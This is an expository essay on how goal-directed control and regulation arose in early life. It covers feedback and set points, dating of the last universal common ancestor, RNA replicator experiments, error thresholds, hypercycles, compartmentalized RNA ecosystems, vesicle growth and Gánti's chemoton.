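# The Origin of Goal-Directed Control in Early Life: Regulation, Behaviour and the Evolution of Agency

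## What goal-directed control is and how its origin can be studied

A system has goal-directed control if it can adjust what it does to bring about a particular condition and maintain that condition when circumstances change. Every living cell has this ability, but nothing on Earth had it when the planet formed about four and a half billion years ago. Biologists, chemists and philosophers have tried to work out how it arose.

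The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good example of what needs explaining. Suppose the water around it contains no glucose but does contain another sugar, galactose, which is more concentrated on one side. The cell turns at random as it swims, but it turns less often while the concentration around it is rising, so it moves towards the richer side. Meanwhile it starts to make the enzymes that digest galactose. Without galactose, a protein called a repressor sits on the genes for those enzymes and blocks the machinery that reads them. When the sugar arrives, the repressor comes off. According to *Glucose Transport in Escherichia coli*, the same galactose-binding protein serves both the pump that brings the sugar into the cell and the sensing that guides the swimming.

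The swimming is behavioural control, in which the cell changes its place in its surroundings or changes the surroundings themselves. Making the enzymes is internal regulation, in which the cell adjusts its own chemistry to changed conditions. A cell can respond to most problems in either way. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, the science writer Ball (2023) gives the example of an organism facing a rise in temperature or salinity. It might use internal regulation to buffer its interior against the change. It might instead use behavioural control, either acting on its surroundings to restore the old conditions or leaving for somewhere better. Ball adds that biology has no general theory of which response to expect in which circumstances.

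Both responses have a similar structure. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, distinguish the mechanisms that do a cell's work, such as the rotating filaments that propel it or the apparatus that makes its proteins, from the mechanisms that adjust that work, which provide second-order control. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of minimal cognition*, reserved the second-order label for swimming guided by chemical signals. They denied it to the switch for lactose enzymes, a close relative of the galactose switch, which they regarded as just more metabolism. *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* lists both the guided swimming and the lactose switch as minimal examples of second-order regulation. The disagreement is about where cognition begins. The broader usage is more convenient for the history of control, since a repressor adjusts the supply of an enzyme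 without doing the enzyme's job.

### Negative feedback, set points and the thermostat

A heater that runs at a constant rate might keep a room 15 °C warmer than the air outdoors. When it is 5 °C outside, the room is at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the room cools to 10 °C, because the heater's output doesn't depend on the room's temperature.

With a thermostat set to 20 °C, the heater supplies enough extra heat to warm the room by 9 °C for every degree the room is below 20 °C. On the same cold night, the room settles at 19 °C, because the 1 °C shortfall adds 9 °C of warming to the original 15 °C and keeps the room 24 °C above the −5 °C outside. The cold snap therefore lowers the room temperature by 1 °C instead of 10 °C. More generally, if a disturbance alone would shift the temperature by *D* degrees, and the thermostat adds *k* degrees of warming per degree of shortfall,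 the remaining shift is *D*/(1 + *k*) degrees.

This is negative feedback, in which a departure from some state causes changes that reduce the departure. The value to which the system returns is its set point, here 20 °C. The room returns to exactly 20 °C only when the weather returns to its earlier state. A larger *k* leaves a smaller error, but if the heater responds late, a strong response makes the temperature overshoot and oscillate. The heater's output is also limited. If it can warm the room to at most 30 °C above the outdoor temperature, then at −20 °C outside it runs at full power and the room reaches only 10 °C.

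A set point need not be stored anywhere as a number. Suppose a cell makes 100 molecules of some substance each minute and breaks down a tenth of whatever it has. At 1,000 molecules, gains and losses balance. At 1,500 the cell loses 150 a minute and gains 100, so the number falls back towards 1,000; at 500 it rises. This meets the definition of negative feedback, although no part of the cell measures anything. *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* calls such cases dynamic stability and keeps the word regulation for systems with a dedicated part that is sensitive to a change and alters the main process in response. The thermostat has such a part, and so does the bacterium with its repressor. The distinction matters for the early history of life because dynamic stability is common in chemistry and arises easily, while a dedicated regulator had to evolve.

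A thermostat's goal, unlike a bacterium's, comes from someone else. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a project description from a research centre in Brussels, includes thermostats among goal-directed systems, along with hearts and immune cells. That seems fair in the sense that a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. But a setting of 20 °C serves the people in the room, and someone could change it to 15 °C without making the thermostat work any better or worse. Ball makes the same point about programmed robots, whose goals come from the designer.

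The other difference is that a thermostat stays intact even when the room is cold, and can hang on the wall switched off for years. But a bacterium's parts degrade continually, and as Bechtel and Bich stress, the cell has to take in matter and energy to repair and rebuild itself. A system is precarious if it falls apart unless its own activity keeps rebuilding it. Its viability is how far it is from the conditions under which it would cease to exist. Other things being equal, a cell with ten hours of energy in reserve is more viable than one with an hour's worth.

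One of these two ideas can apply without the other. An engineer could build a thermostat whose battery fails permanently below 5 °C. It would then protect its own ability to work by heating the room, so the room temperature would affect its viability, which is not true of an ordinary thermostat. But its casing, sensor and wiring would stay intact whether or not it did anything. The bacterium depends much more closely on its own activity, because it uses the sugar it reaches and digests to make, among other things, more of the equipment for reaching and digesting sugar.

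### Persisting, being selected and having a goal

Discussions of early life often conflate three claims: that a thing persists, that natural selection shaped it, and that it pursues a goal. Any of these can be true without the others.

A living thing persists by being in constant flux, as Mitchell puts it in *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will*, but so do some things that are not alive. When a shallow pan of liquid is heated from below, the liquid organises itself into convection cells, rolling currents that last as long as the heat flows. CLEA does not call these cells goal-directed, on the ground that they are fragile: a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy one. Fragility seems the wrong test, or at least an incomplete one, because a convection cell will often re-form after gentle stirring, and every organism can be killed by some disturbances. A better reason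 not to call the cells goal-directed is that when the heat fades, no part of a cell adjusts its activity to compensate.

Selection is distinct from regulation and requires only that things vary, that copies inherit the variations, and that some variants leave more copies than others. A molecule that copies faster than its neighbours will become common even if it regulates nothing. Selection also shaped the cheetah's claw, although the claw itself corrects nothing. A thermostat, by contrast, has a set point but no history of natural selection.

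The claims also call for different tests. Observation can show whether something persists, but showing selection requires comparing variants over generations. To show that a system pursues a goal, even in the thin sense used so far, one has to disturb it and see whether it changes its activity in a way that brings it back. Whether this thin sense amounts to agency has long been disputed.

CLEA is half right to argue that evolutionary theory explains goals that assist survival but takes the first goal, survival itself, for granted. Selection can start without any goal, because copying and variation are enough, and it can then favour variants that happen to contain a useful feedback. But it cannot favour a feedback that has never occurred. Some chemistry had to produce the first one, and we cannot work out from the theory of selection alone what that chemistry was or how likely it was to occur.

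So the history has to cover the replicators, metabolisms and protocells that came before the first bacterium. A replicator is anything that gets copied and passes its variations on to the copies. A metabolism is the network of reactions by which a system takes in matter and energy and rebuilds itself. A protocell is a compartment that encloses reactions and can grow and divide, but is simpler than any living cell.

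### Evidence about events four billion years ago

Rocks preserve limited evidence of early life. Westall (2025) reviews the oldest traces in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* and finds tenuous signs in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old and abundant ones from 3.5 billion years ago onwards. Older evidence is rare and contentious. One zircon crystal from Western Australia contains 4.1-billion-year-old graphite whose carbon isotopes could be explained about equally well by a biological origin, processes in the Earth's crust, or material from space. Many microbes never fossilise, and most decay to some extent before minerals can enclose them.

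Genes provide evidence from further back. The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the organism or population from which both bacteria and archaea (the other great group of simple microbes) descend. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dated it to about 4.2 billion years ago. The study used five pairs of genes that arose by duplication before LUCA, which therefore carried both copies. Every later split between species appears twice in each pair's family tree and must have the same date both times, which in effect lets a single fossil calibrate two points. The main analyses put LUCA between 4.09 and 4.33 billion years ago, with a composite range of 3.94 to 4.52 billion.

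It is unclear how far such dates can be trusted. The composite range reaches back to 4.51 billion years ago, the team's date for the Moon-forming collision, which they treated as the earliest possible limit. Westall points to a newer date of 4.36 billion years ago for the collision, which would rule out the oldest part of the range and leave little time for life to begin before a LUCA of 4.3 billion years ago. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* raises a more serious problem. When standard clock methods are free to place one ancient family of enzymes before the Earth formed, they put its origin at least three billion years before the planet existed. Two of the five gene pairs in the LUCA study belong to that family. Moody and colleagues got compatible dates when they left out each gene in turn, but that check would not detect an error if the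 clocks share a faulty assumption about how early proteins evolved. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, a study from June 2026, starts by assuming only that bacteria and archaea split between 4.4 and 3.5 billion years ago.

LUCA's gene content is even harder to determine. Moody and colleagues compared 700 genomes, half bacterial and half archaeal, and estimated for each gene family the probability that LUCA had it. They estimated that LUCA's genome encoded about 2,657 proteins, similar to a modern microbe's, but could place only 399 gene families in it with reasonable confidence. The estimates differ so much partly because uncertain families still add to the expected total. If ten families each had a 30% chance of being present, we would expect LUCA to have had about three of them, without knowing which three. The team then converted the expected number of families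 into a number of proteins using the ratio in living microbes, which may not have held four billion years ago. *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor* (Crapitto, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) compared eight earlier reconstructions and found that no two showed even moderate agreement, although some came close to the consensus of the rest.

Mrnjavac, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) presented a rival picture in *Intermediate stages in the origin of metabolism at a phosphorylating hydrothermal vent*, published in August 2026. They examined the enzymes for 361 basic reactions that build amino acids, the bases of DNA and RNA, and helper molecules called cofactors. They traced 166 enzymes to LUCA, and inferred that 89 arose later on the way to bacteria and 38 on the way to archaea. They argue that LUCA could not yet run its own metabolism, and that metals in a hydrothermal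 vent catalysed the reactions for which it lacked enzymes. William Martin, the study's senior author, told Pappas in *Life on Earth may have emerged not once, but twice* that the genetic methods used to infer a complex LUCA can mislead over such long spans of time. His own group's inference could also be wrong, because LUCA may have had some of the enzymes now found only in bacteria, and the archaea may have lost them.

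This disagreement affects how early we should place the origin of control. Bechtel and Bich note that no cell has the energy or room to make all its possible proteins at once. If LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, it must have regulated their production, which would make internal regulation older than LUCA. If LUCA was instead an incomplete chemical system housed in rock, with the vent supplying what it lacked, much of the regulation found in cells today could have evolved later, perhaps separately in bacteria and archaea.

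Laboratory chemistry can show which steps were possible. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide in water, left overnight with nickel or iron, yield formate, acetate and pyruvate. Some microbes use about ten enzymes to make the same compounds from the same gases. Mrnjavac and colleagues count 37 of their 361 reactions that run in the laboratory as they do in cells, with vent metals as catalysts. Their own experiments used phosphite, a phosphorus compound present in some vent rocks, to turn AMP into ADP, a step towards the cell's energy carrier ATP. With palladium, the yield was about 8% in three days, but with nickel it was less than 0.01%. The phosphite was also more concentrated than any that geologists have measured in such rocks. Results like these make a step more believable but cannot establish that it took place.

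Researchers can use simulations to disturb a system thousands of times and observe the results. CLEA's group generates networks of abstract reactions, adds or removes substances and reactions, and records whether a self-maintaining network survives, collapses or turns into a different one. They report that such networks form spontaneously once the set of reactions is large and complex enough, though they do not yet know how large. The model does not represent actual molecules, so it applies very widely but provides little evidence about what happened on Earth.

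The remaining source of evidence is the comparison of living microbes. If bacteria and archaea share a mechanism, they may have inherited it from LUCA, but microbes also pass genes between lineages, and Moody and colleagues estimate that most gene families have moved this way at some time since LUCA. Living bacteria such as *E. coli* have also been evolving for as long as we have, so none of them is a surviving example of the earliest life.

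No fossil records the first regulation or the first behaviour, and it is hard to see how one could, since a repressor releasing a gene leaves no trace in rock. The order of stages is therefore inferred, largely from what each step requires. Copying had to come before anything that selection shaped. A switch for an enzyme is useless until the enzyme exists, and swimming towards sugar helps only a cell that can use the sugar. This reasoning is fairly strong for the parts of a modern bacterium but weaker for simpler systems, some of which may have moved before they regulated anything internally.

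## Copying molecules before there was any control

Selection can begin with something as simple as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit called bases, each of which pairs with a particular partner, so a strand can act as a template. Loose bases line up along it and join into a complementary strand, which then acts as a template for the original sequence. Now and then a wrong base gets in. RNA is a replicator because its sequence can be copied and later copies repeat such mistakes.

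A population of RNA grows if copying adds molecules faster than breakdown removes them. If each molecule yields a new copy every 10 hours on average and lasts for 20, a variant could overtake it by yielding a copy every 8 hours or by lasting for 30. The shape an RNA folds into affects the outcome only through these two rates. *Modelling the prebiotic origins of regulation and agency in evolving protocell ecologies* (Shirt-Ediss, Ferrero-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes bare replicators as varying in just two respects, copying speed and resistance to breakdown by water. This description leaves out the accuracy of copying, which also matters a great deal.

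### The shrinking RNA of 1967

In the classic demonstration, *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) of the University of Illinois put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with bases and the virus's own copying enzyme, a replicase. After 20 minutes they moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture into a tube of fresh bases and enzyme, and they repeated this for 74 transfers. They gradually cut the time between transfers to 15 minutes, then 10, 7 and finally 5, so that the RNA the enzyme finished copying soonest would make up most of each new sample.

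After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme now made 2.6 times as much RNA by weight per minute. Each molecule was 17% as long as the original, so the enzyme was making about 15 times as many copies per minute (2.6/0.17).

Shorter molecules outcompeted longer ones because the replicase copies its template base by base and finishes a short one sooner. Inside a bacterium, the virus needs its genes for a protein coat and for the replicase. In the tube it needed no coat, and the experimenters supplied the replicase, so an RNA that lost those genes was at no disadvantage. Small differences in speed also compound. In five minutes, an RNA molecule that doubles every minute becomes 32, while one that doubles every five minutes becomes two.

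The replicase could not finish copying random fragments of the viral RNA, but the survivor had retained whatever the enzyme needs to recognise and copy a template. Spiegelman's laboratory later selected variants that kept multiplying in the presence of chemicals that interfere with copying. So bare RNA can adapt to its surroundings, but even this adaptation was a way of getting copied faster.

The experiment used an enzyme from a modern virus and a timetable that favoured speed above everything else, so it should not be read as a re-enactment of early life. Longer intervals with few bases might have favoured durable molecules instead. But the difficulty it exposed is general. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023), in *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, cite it against the expectation that replicating molecules would evolve into organisms more or less by themselves, because short templates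 outcompete long ones and complexity does not easily build up.

### The error threshold

Copying errors also limit length, and Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, worked out by how much. Let the best sequence in a population produce *σ* copies in the time that an average competitor produces one. Let *u* be the chance of an error at each base, and *L* the number of bases. A copy is perfect only if every base is right, which has a probability of (1 − *u*)^*L*, or roughly e^(−*uL*) when errors are rare. The best sequence can hold its place only if its perfect copies alone keep pace with the competition, that is, if *σ*e^(−*uL*) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the maximum length:

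*L*max ≈ ln *σ* / *u*

With a tenfold advantage (*σ* = 10) and errors at 1% of bases, the limit is 2.3/0.01, or about 230 bases. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the advantage.

The review *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* sets out equations for a population divided into two groups, the best sequence and all its mutants. If we ignore the rare mutants that turn back into the original, the best sequence settles at a share of (*σQ* − 1)/(*σ* − 1), where *Q* is the fraction of its copies that are perfect. In the example above, a best sequence of 100 bases would make up about 30% of the population, and one of 200 bases only 4%. Beyond about 230 bases, the best sequence disappears. Copying continues at full speed, but the population is now a drifting collection of mutants, and selection can no longer preserve the best sequence.

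The limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage *σ*, so raising *σ* from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to 460 bases, while cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 2,300. Accuracy therefore matters more, but accurate copying today depends on enzymes whose genes are much longer than 230 bases. A population would need accurate copying to keep the long sequences that make accurate copying possible, a problem known as Eigen's paradox.

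The limit may be looser than the formula suggests. *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution* reports that Kun and colleagues argued the limit should not have held back very early life, partly because some mutations do no harm. If half of all errors made no difference, for example, the effective error rate would be 0.5% and the limit would double. That would help a small ribozyme, an RNA that acts as a catalyst, but the limit would still be far below the length of the gene for a modern copying enzyme.

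*Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* divides attempts to resolve the paradox into two groups. In one, sequence length and copying accuracy increase together in small steps. In the other, several short sequences coexist and together carry the information that no single one could hold.

### Parasites and the hypercycle

Parasites make coexistence difficult. Spiegelman's shortened RNA did no damage because each transfer supplied fresh enzyme. But if the RNA itself has to provide the copying catalyst, the same shortening can be fatal. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* describes how this happens. Most mutations in a copying ribozyme destroy its ability to copy but leave it usable as a template, so other ribozymes keep copying it. The mutant can then lose the parts it no longer uses, which makes it even quicker to copy.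 These parasites crowd out the working ribozymes they depend on.

Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a way for several sequences to persist together. In a hypercycle of four members, A helps copy B, B helps copy C, C helps copy D, and D helps copy A. Four sequences of 200 bases could together carry 800 bases of information, although the error threshold in the example above rules out a single sequence of that length. No member can simply outgrow and eliminate the others, because its own copying depends on theirs.

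This works as long as nothing mutates. The review *Hypercycle* recounts that the biologist John Maynard Smith soon pointed out that the help each member gives is altruistic. If a mutant of B gives more help to C, the benefit reaches the mutant's descendants only after passing round the whole ring, and ordinary B molecules share it equally. A mutant that receives more help from A gains at once, even if it gives none to C. *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability* calls this a selfish parasite and distinguishes it from a shortcut parasite, such as a mutant of B that helps D directly. C then drops out of the ring, and repeated shortcuts can reduce the system to a single replicator.

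Size is a further problem. Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund argued that in a ring of five or more members, the numbers swing so widely that one member is likely to die out by chance, which breaks the ring. A ring of four or fewer lasts longer but, according to *Hypercycle*, carries too little information to get past the threshold. The hypercycle may explain how different sequences avoid driving each other extinct, but not how they could keep helping each other once they mutate. *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* concludes that the hypercycle can survive only if membranes enclose its members and selection acts on the enclosed groups.

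### Replication first or metabolism first

All of this assumes that something copies RNA and that there are bases to copy it with. In replication-first accounts, self-copying molecules, probably RNA, came first and metabolism evolved around them. In metabolism-first accounts, networks of reactions came first, and replicators arose from their products.

For a long time, supporters of the replication-first view had no RNA that could do the copying unaided. Chemistry World's *An evolving, self-replicating RNA system adds weight to 'RNA World' theory* describes a pair of ribozymes from Gerald Joyce's laboratory that build each other by joining large ready-made pieces, which leaves little room for new sequences. Ribozymes that copied RNA more freely were 150 to 300 bases long, and none could make either of its own two strands.

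The best evidence now is a ribozyme called QT45, which is only 45 bases long. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues found it by putting about 10^13 random sequences through 18 rounds of selection and mutation (*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, 2026). QT45 works in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C and joins blocks of three bases. Given all 64 possible blocks, it made its complementary strand with 94.1% of bases correct. In a separate reaction, given selected blocks and one ready-made piece of six bases, it made a copy of itself. The yield in each case was about 0.2% after 72 days.

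Self-copying puts conflicting demands on a molecule like QT45, which has to fold to act as a catalyst and unfold to act as a template. It also binds to its complementary strand, forming an inactive double strand. The six-base piece was included to keep part of the template free.

These reactions do not yet sustain themselves. The team measured a half-life of about 117 days for QT45 in its standard reaction mixture, so roughly a third of the catalyst would break down in 72 days, far more than the reaction replaces. Accuracy is also a problem. With a 5.9% error rate and a tenfold advantage, Eigen's formula gives a limit of 39 bases, slightly too few for QT45. Using a model based on the measured activity of thousands of mutants, the team estimated that working variants would make up less than 0.5% of the population. At 97.4% accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has reached, they would make up about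 12%.

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life* presents the ribozyme QT45 as support for the spontaneous emergence of self-copying RNA. That seems fair as far as emergence goes, since Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10^16 would fold into this kind of ribozyme, and 10^16 RNA molecules of 45 bases weigh only about a quarter of a milligram. It is harder to explain where even that much RNA would have come from, along with a steady supply of building blocks already carrying the phosphates that power their joining.

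Here the metabolism-first side has the advantage. Its best evidence is the metal-catalysed vent chemistry that Mrnjavac and colleagues compiled, which starts from gases and minerals and needs no RNA. But showing that each reaction works does not show that together they would form a self-sustaining network. It is also unclear how such a network would pass on improvements, and selection cannot accumulate improvements without some kind of inheritance. If one patch of rock contains a better catalyst, the reactions there run faster, but the catalyst stays in the rock. A change in the mixture itself may last no longer than the batch of chemicals in which it occurred.

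Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, argued that templates, membranes and metabolism would be unlikely to form a working cell if they had developed separately and merged only late. The 2025 simulations by Shirt-Ediss and colleagues accordingly start with protocells that already have a simple metabolism. They also assume that a protocell passes its composition and properties on to its offspring without difficulty, which the team calls a crude simplification. Researchers can therefore use the model to study what regulation would do for protocells that already have inheritance, but not how inheritance began.

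Whether RNA copying or vent chemistry came first is unresolved, and evidence for one is not really evidence against the other, because RNA copying needs a supply of materials and vent chemistry needs a way to preserve improvements. The order may matter less than it seems for the history of control, because neither QT45 nor the vent chemistry has a part that adjusts its activity to conditions.

### Persistence without a goal

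The chemist Addy Pross has argued that replicating systems have their own kind of stability, which he calls dynamic kinetic stability. A population of replicators can last even though its members are fragile, because copying replaces them as fast as they break down, whereas a diamond lasts because its bonds are hard to break. If a tenth of the molecules break down each hour and copying makes up the loss, the population is the same size a day later, but only about 8% of the original molecules are left. Pross sees natural selection among living things as continuing a process that starts in chemistry, in which replicators give way to others that are better at persisting in this way.

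Dynamic stability explains how something can be both fragile and long-lasting, and it applies to bacteria as well as to RNA. If someone removes half the molecules from a population of RNA, the rest have more bases each, so copying speeds up and the population recovers. This doesn't mean the replicators are trying to persist, because they have no dedicated part that responds to the loss. If the supply of bases permanently falls by half, the population shrinks.

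Within a few transfers, Spiegelman's RNA had lost the ability to make viruses, which is the only way Qβ RNA persists outside a laboratory. Nothing in the tubes counteracted this loss, because it was an advantage for as long as the transfers continued. The sequence that the replicase copied fastest persisted, but it would have lasted only until the experimenters stopped the transfers.

### Copying inside droplets

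Norikazu Ichihashi, Ryo Mizuuchi and their colleagues in Japan have spent more than a decade testing whether compartments restrain parasites. Their "host" is an RNA of about 2,000 bases that carries the gene for the Qβ replicase. They mix it with the protein-making machinery of *E. coli*, which makes the replicase from the gene, and the replicase then copies the RNA. Parasitic RNAs soon appear spontaneously. They are typically about 220 bases long, have lost the gene, and multiply much faster than the host.

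In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) ran this mixture in an ordinary tube and in water droplets suspended in oil, with each droplet about two thousandths of a millimetre across. They diluted both versions fivefold with fresh material every five hours. In both, parasites appeared within 10 hours and came to outnumber the hosts by about 100 to one, and then hosts and parasites both declined. In the tube the team could eventually detect neither, but in the droplets both recovered after 45 hours and their numbers then rose and fell in cycles.

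The recovery depends on hosts ending up in droplets without parasites. At one low point that the team considered, there was one parasite for every four droplets. If the parasites spread out at random, the chance that a droplet has none is e^(−0.25), or 78%, so most hosts could multiply undisturbed. A droplet also keeps the replicase close to the RNA that encodes it, whereas in an open tube the few enzyme molecules drift away and rarely meet a template.

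The hosts also evolved. After 215 hours, Bansho and colleagues tested an evolved host against a hundredfold excess of parasites. The original host had barely multiplied under these conditions, but the evolved one produced about as much RNA as the parasites did, mainly because its replicase had become poor at copying them. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, extended the run to 120 rounds and found new parasites of about 1,000 and 500 bases, descended from the evolved hosts.

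Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, found that a single starting RNA had given rise to five lineages, three of hosts and two of parasites, by round 240, after 1,200 hours. The lineages' shares of the population fluctuated wildly at first and became fairly steady over about the last 50 rounds. One host's replicase copied all five. Two further runs, which began from droplets saved at round 76, also produced several coexisting lineages. When the team started a new run with one representative of each lineage, four of the five persisted for at least 22 rounds and one host died out.

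This is much more than the 1967 experiment produced, but it depends on how the droplets are handled. In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* (2026), Yukawa and colleagues from Ichihashi's group used a flow reactor that diluted the droplets more often. Over 5,000 hours the RNA lost its diversity and frequently went extinct. They attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter time for reactions between dilutions, while AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) puts more weight on the constant mixing. The reactor changed both at once, so the two explanations are hard to separate. In either case, a compartment seems to protect a host only if its contents stay together long enough.

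These experiments can't show how the first replicators behaved, because they use a viral gene and the elaborate machinery of a modern bacterium. The droplets aren't protocells either, because stirring divides them and a droplet full of hosts does not produce more droplets than an empty one.

If the contents of compartments do make them grow and divide, selection acts on each compartment as a whole. Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter modelled this with the stochastic corrector, which relies partly on chance. If a protocell contains two parasites, and each is equally likely to end up in either daughter, half of all divisions will leave one daughter free of parasites, and its descendants will grow faster. With ten parasites this happens in only one division in 512, so random division removes parasites most effectively when each compartment holds few molecules.

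Inside a protocell, an RNA can spread for reasons other than how fast it is copied. In open water, an RNA that helped to make bases would supply its competitors as much as itself, and if it also took longer to copy, it would lose. In a protocell, most of the benefit stays with the RNA and the molecules enclosed with it. If they enable their protocell to divide every 8 hours instead of every 10, it has 32 descendants after 40 hours, while its neighbours have 16 each. Selection could therefore favour molecules that built membrane, captured energy or, eventually, adjusted the activity of other molecules. Such adjustment was useful because a membrane that keeps helpful molecules together also creates hazards for the chemistry inside it.

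## Why an enclosed chemistry needed internal regulation

Water is the most immediate hazard for an enclosed chemistry. Simple membranes let water through much faster than most of the substances dissolved in it, and water flows towards the side with the higher concentration of dissolved particles. RNA is too large to escape, and its negative charge keeps positive ions inside too. If the reactions in a protocell double the number of trapped particles while the concentration outside stays the same, the protocell has to double in volume or burst.

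Living cells have machinery to deal with incoming water. Shirt-Ediss describes how *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, collects the water in internal sacs and squeezes it out, and how channels in *E. coli* open when the membrane stretches and release small molecules. Early protocells could not have had such elaborate machinery, so their volume would have changed with their chemistry. Changes in volume link reactions that share no chemicals. If one reaction doubles the total number of dissolved particles, water enters and halves the concentration of everything else. A reaction that needs two of those other molecules to meet then runs at a quarter of its former rate per unit volume.

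A protocell's food has to enter through its membrane. When a spherical protocell doubles in diameter, its membrane area grows fourfold but its volume grows eightfold, so each unit of volume gets half as much food. A leakier membrane would let more food in, but it would also let out small molecules that the protocell's reactions still need. The first membranes were probably quite leaky, so starvation may have become a serious problem only as membranes became less leaky.

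Waste builds up for the same reason. If the reactions produce 1,000 waste molecules a minute and 1% of the waste inside leaks out each minute, the stock rises until it reaches 100,000 molecules, when 1,000 leave every minute. If metabolism doubles, the stock of waste doubles too. The extra waste draws in more water and can push reversible reactions backwards.

A protocell's membrane and contents also have to grow at matching rates. Suppose a protocell divides whenever its membrane has doubled, which takes 10 hours, but its contents double every 8. After 40 hours there are 16 protocells and 32 times the original contents, so each protocell holds twice as much for the same area of membrane. If the contents take 12.5 hours to double, each protocell is only half as full after 50 hours. *Consistency Principle in Biological Dynamical Systems* (2008) describes model cells that kept roughly the same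 composition from one division to the next when nutrients entered at the rate that gave the best growth. The modellers achieved this by tuning the membrane's permeability or adding a mechanism that actively brought nutrients in, whereas a real protocell had nobody to make such adjustments.

### Vesicles that gained membrane from their neighbours

Some of the matching can happen through physics alone, as Irene Chen, Richard Roberts and Jack Szostak showed in 2004. They worked with vesicles, hollow spheres of membrane about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. The membranes were made of fatty acids, soap-like molecules that continually leave one vesicle and join another. The team expected a membrane under pressure from inside to gain more of these molecules than it lost.

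The researchers first loaded vesicles with sugar and diluted the surrounding liquid, so that water entered and stretched them. Then they added an equal quantity of relaxed vesicles. They tracked membrane area with a pair of fluorescent dyes that exchange energy when close together, so the signal weakens as a growing membrane spreads them out. Within about a minute, the stretched vesicles had grown by around 25% and the relaxed ones had shrunk by a similar amount. When all the vesicles were relaxed, their area barely changed. The researchers repeated the test with RNA instead of sugar, at a concentration similar to that in living bacteria. Vesicles full of transfer RNA, a short RNA found in all cells, gained 21% in area, and the relaxed vesicles lost 23%.

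Small bases can leak out of a vesicle, but copying RNA joins them into long chains that stay inside. A vesicle whose RNA copied itself faster should therefore build up pressure sooner and grow by taking membrane from its neighbours, even if the RNA had no other function. Chen, Roberts and Szostak suggested that natural selection among cells could have begun with a single gene.

No RNA was copying itself in these experiments, though, because the vesicles started out full. The vesicles that grew also end up as taut spheres, which are hard to divide. To split into two equal spheres without gaining membrane, a vesicle would first have to lose 29% of its fluid. Vesicles made of a phospholipid, the main kind of molecule in modern membranes, showed no such growth over several hours.

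When a stretched vesicle grows, it relieves the tension that drives its growth, so this is negative feedback. This feedback lasts only while there is spare membrane nearby and the pressure stays within limits. The sugar-filled vesicles tore, spilled some of their contents and resealed when the difference in concentration across their membranes reached about 0.7 moles per litre.

### The chemoton and the autogen

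In 1971 the Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti proposed a more thorough way to synchronize a cell's parts. His hypothetical minimal cell, the chemoton, has a metabolic cycle, a template and a membrane, and each depends on the other two.

The metabolic cycle turns food into waste through a ring of intermediate molecules. Each turn begins with one copy of an intermediate and ends with two, so the cycle multiplies itself. It also produces building blocks for the template and an unfinished form of the membrane molecule. When the building blocks reach a threshold concentration, the template's two strands separate, and a new partner strand forms from the building blocks along each one. Every block that joins releases a small by-product, which completes an unfinished membrane molecule by combining with it. The finished molecules enter the membrane, and when its area has doubled, the chemoton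 divides.

The membrane therefore can't grow faster than template copying allows. If copying a template uses 100 building blocks, it releases 100 by-product molecules, enough to finish exactly 100 membrane molecules. Copying can't go faster than the metabolic cycle supplies the building blocks, and the cycle needs the membrane to keep its molecules from drifting apart.

This coupling gives some stability. In an early computer study, *A Simulation Study on the Chemoton*, Csendes (1984) found that the chemoton could function stably, grow and multiply. In *Two Different Template Replicators Coexisting in the Same Protocell*, Zachar, Fedor and Szathmáry (2011) simulated individual molecules reacting at random moments. Whatever the starting amounts, each component settled at a typical level, and the chemoton then grew and divided in a regular rhythm. When they added a second template that grew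 up to 100 times faster than the first, both persisted. The two templates drew on a shared precursor through reversible reactions, and division kept reducing both. This is another possible way round Eigen's paradox, because separate short templates could survive together without helping to copy each other.

Other simulations have been less reassuring. Zachar and colleagues cite a model by Andreea Munteanu and Ricard Solé in which small changes in concentration drastically altered the time between divisions. They could not explain why their own result differed. Van Segbroeck, Nowe and Lenaerts (2009) also described the earlier studies as inconsistent. In the 2011 model, the program halved the cell whenever the membrane reached a fixed size, so it could not show whether a real chemoton would have burst before then.

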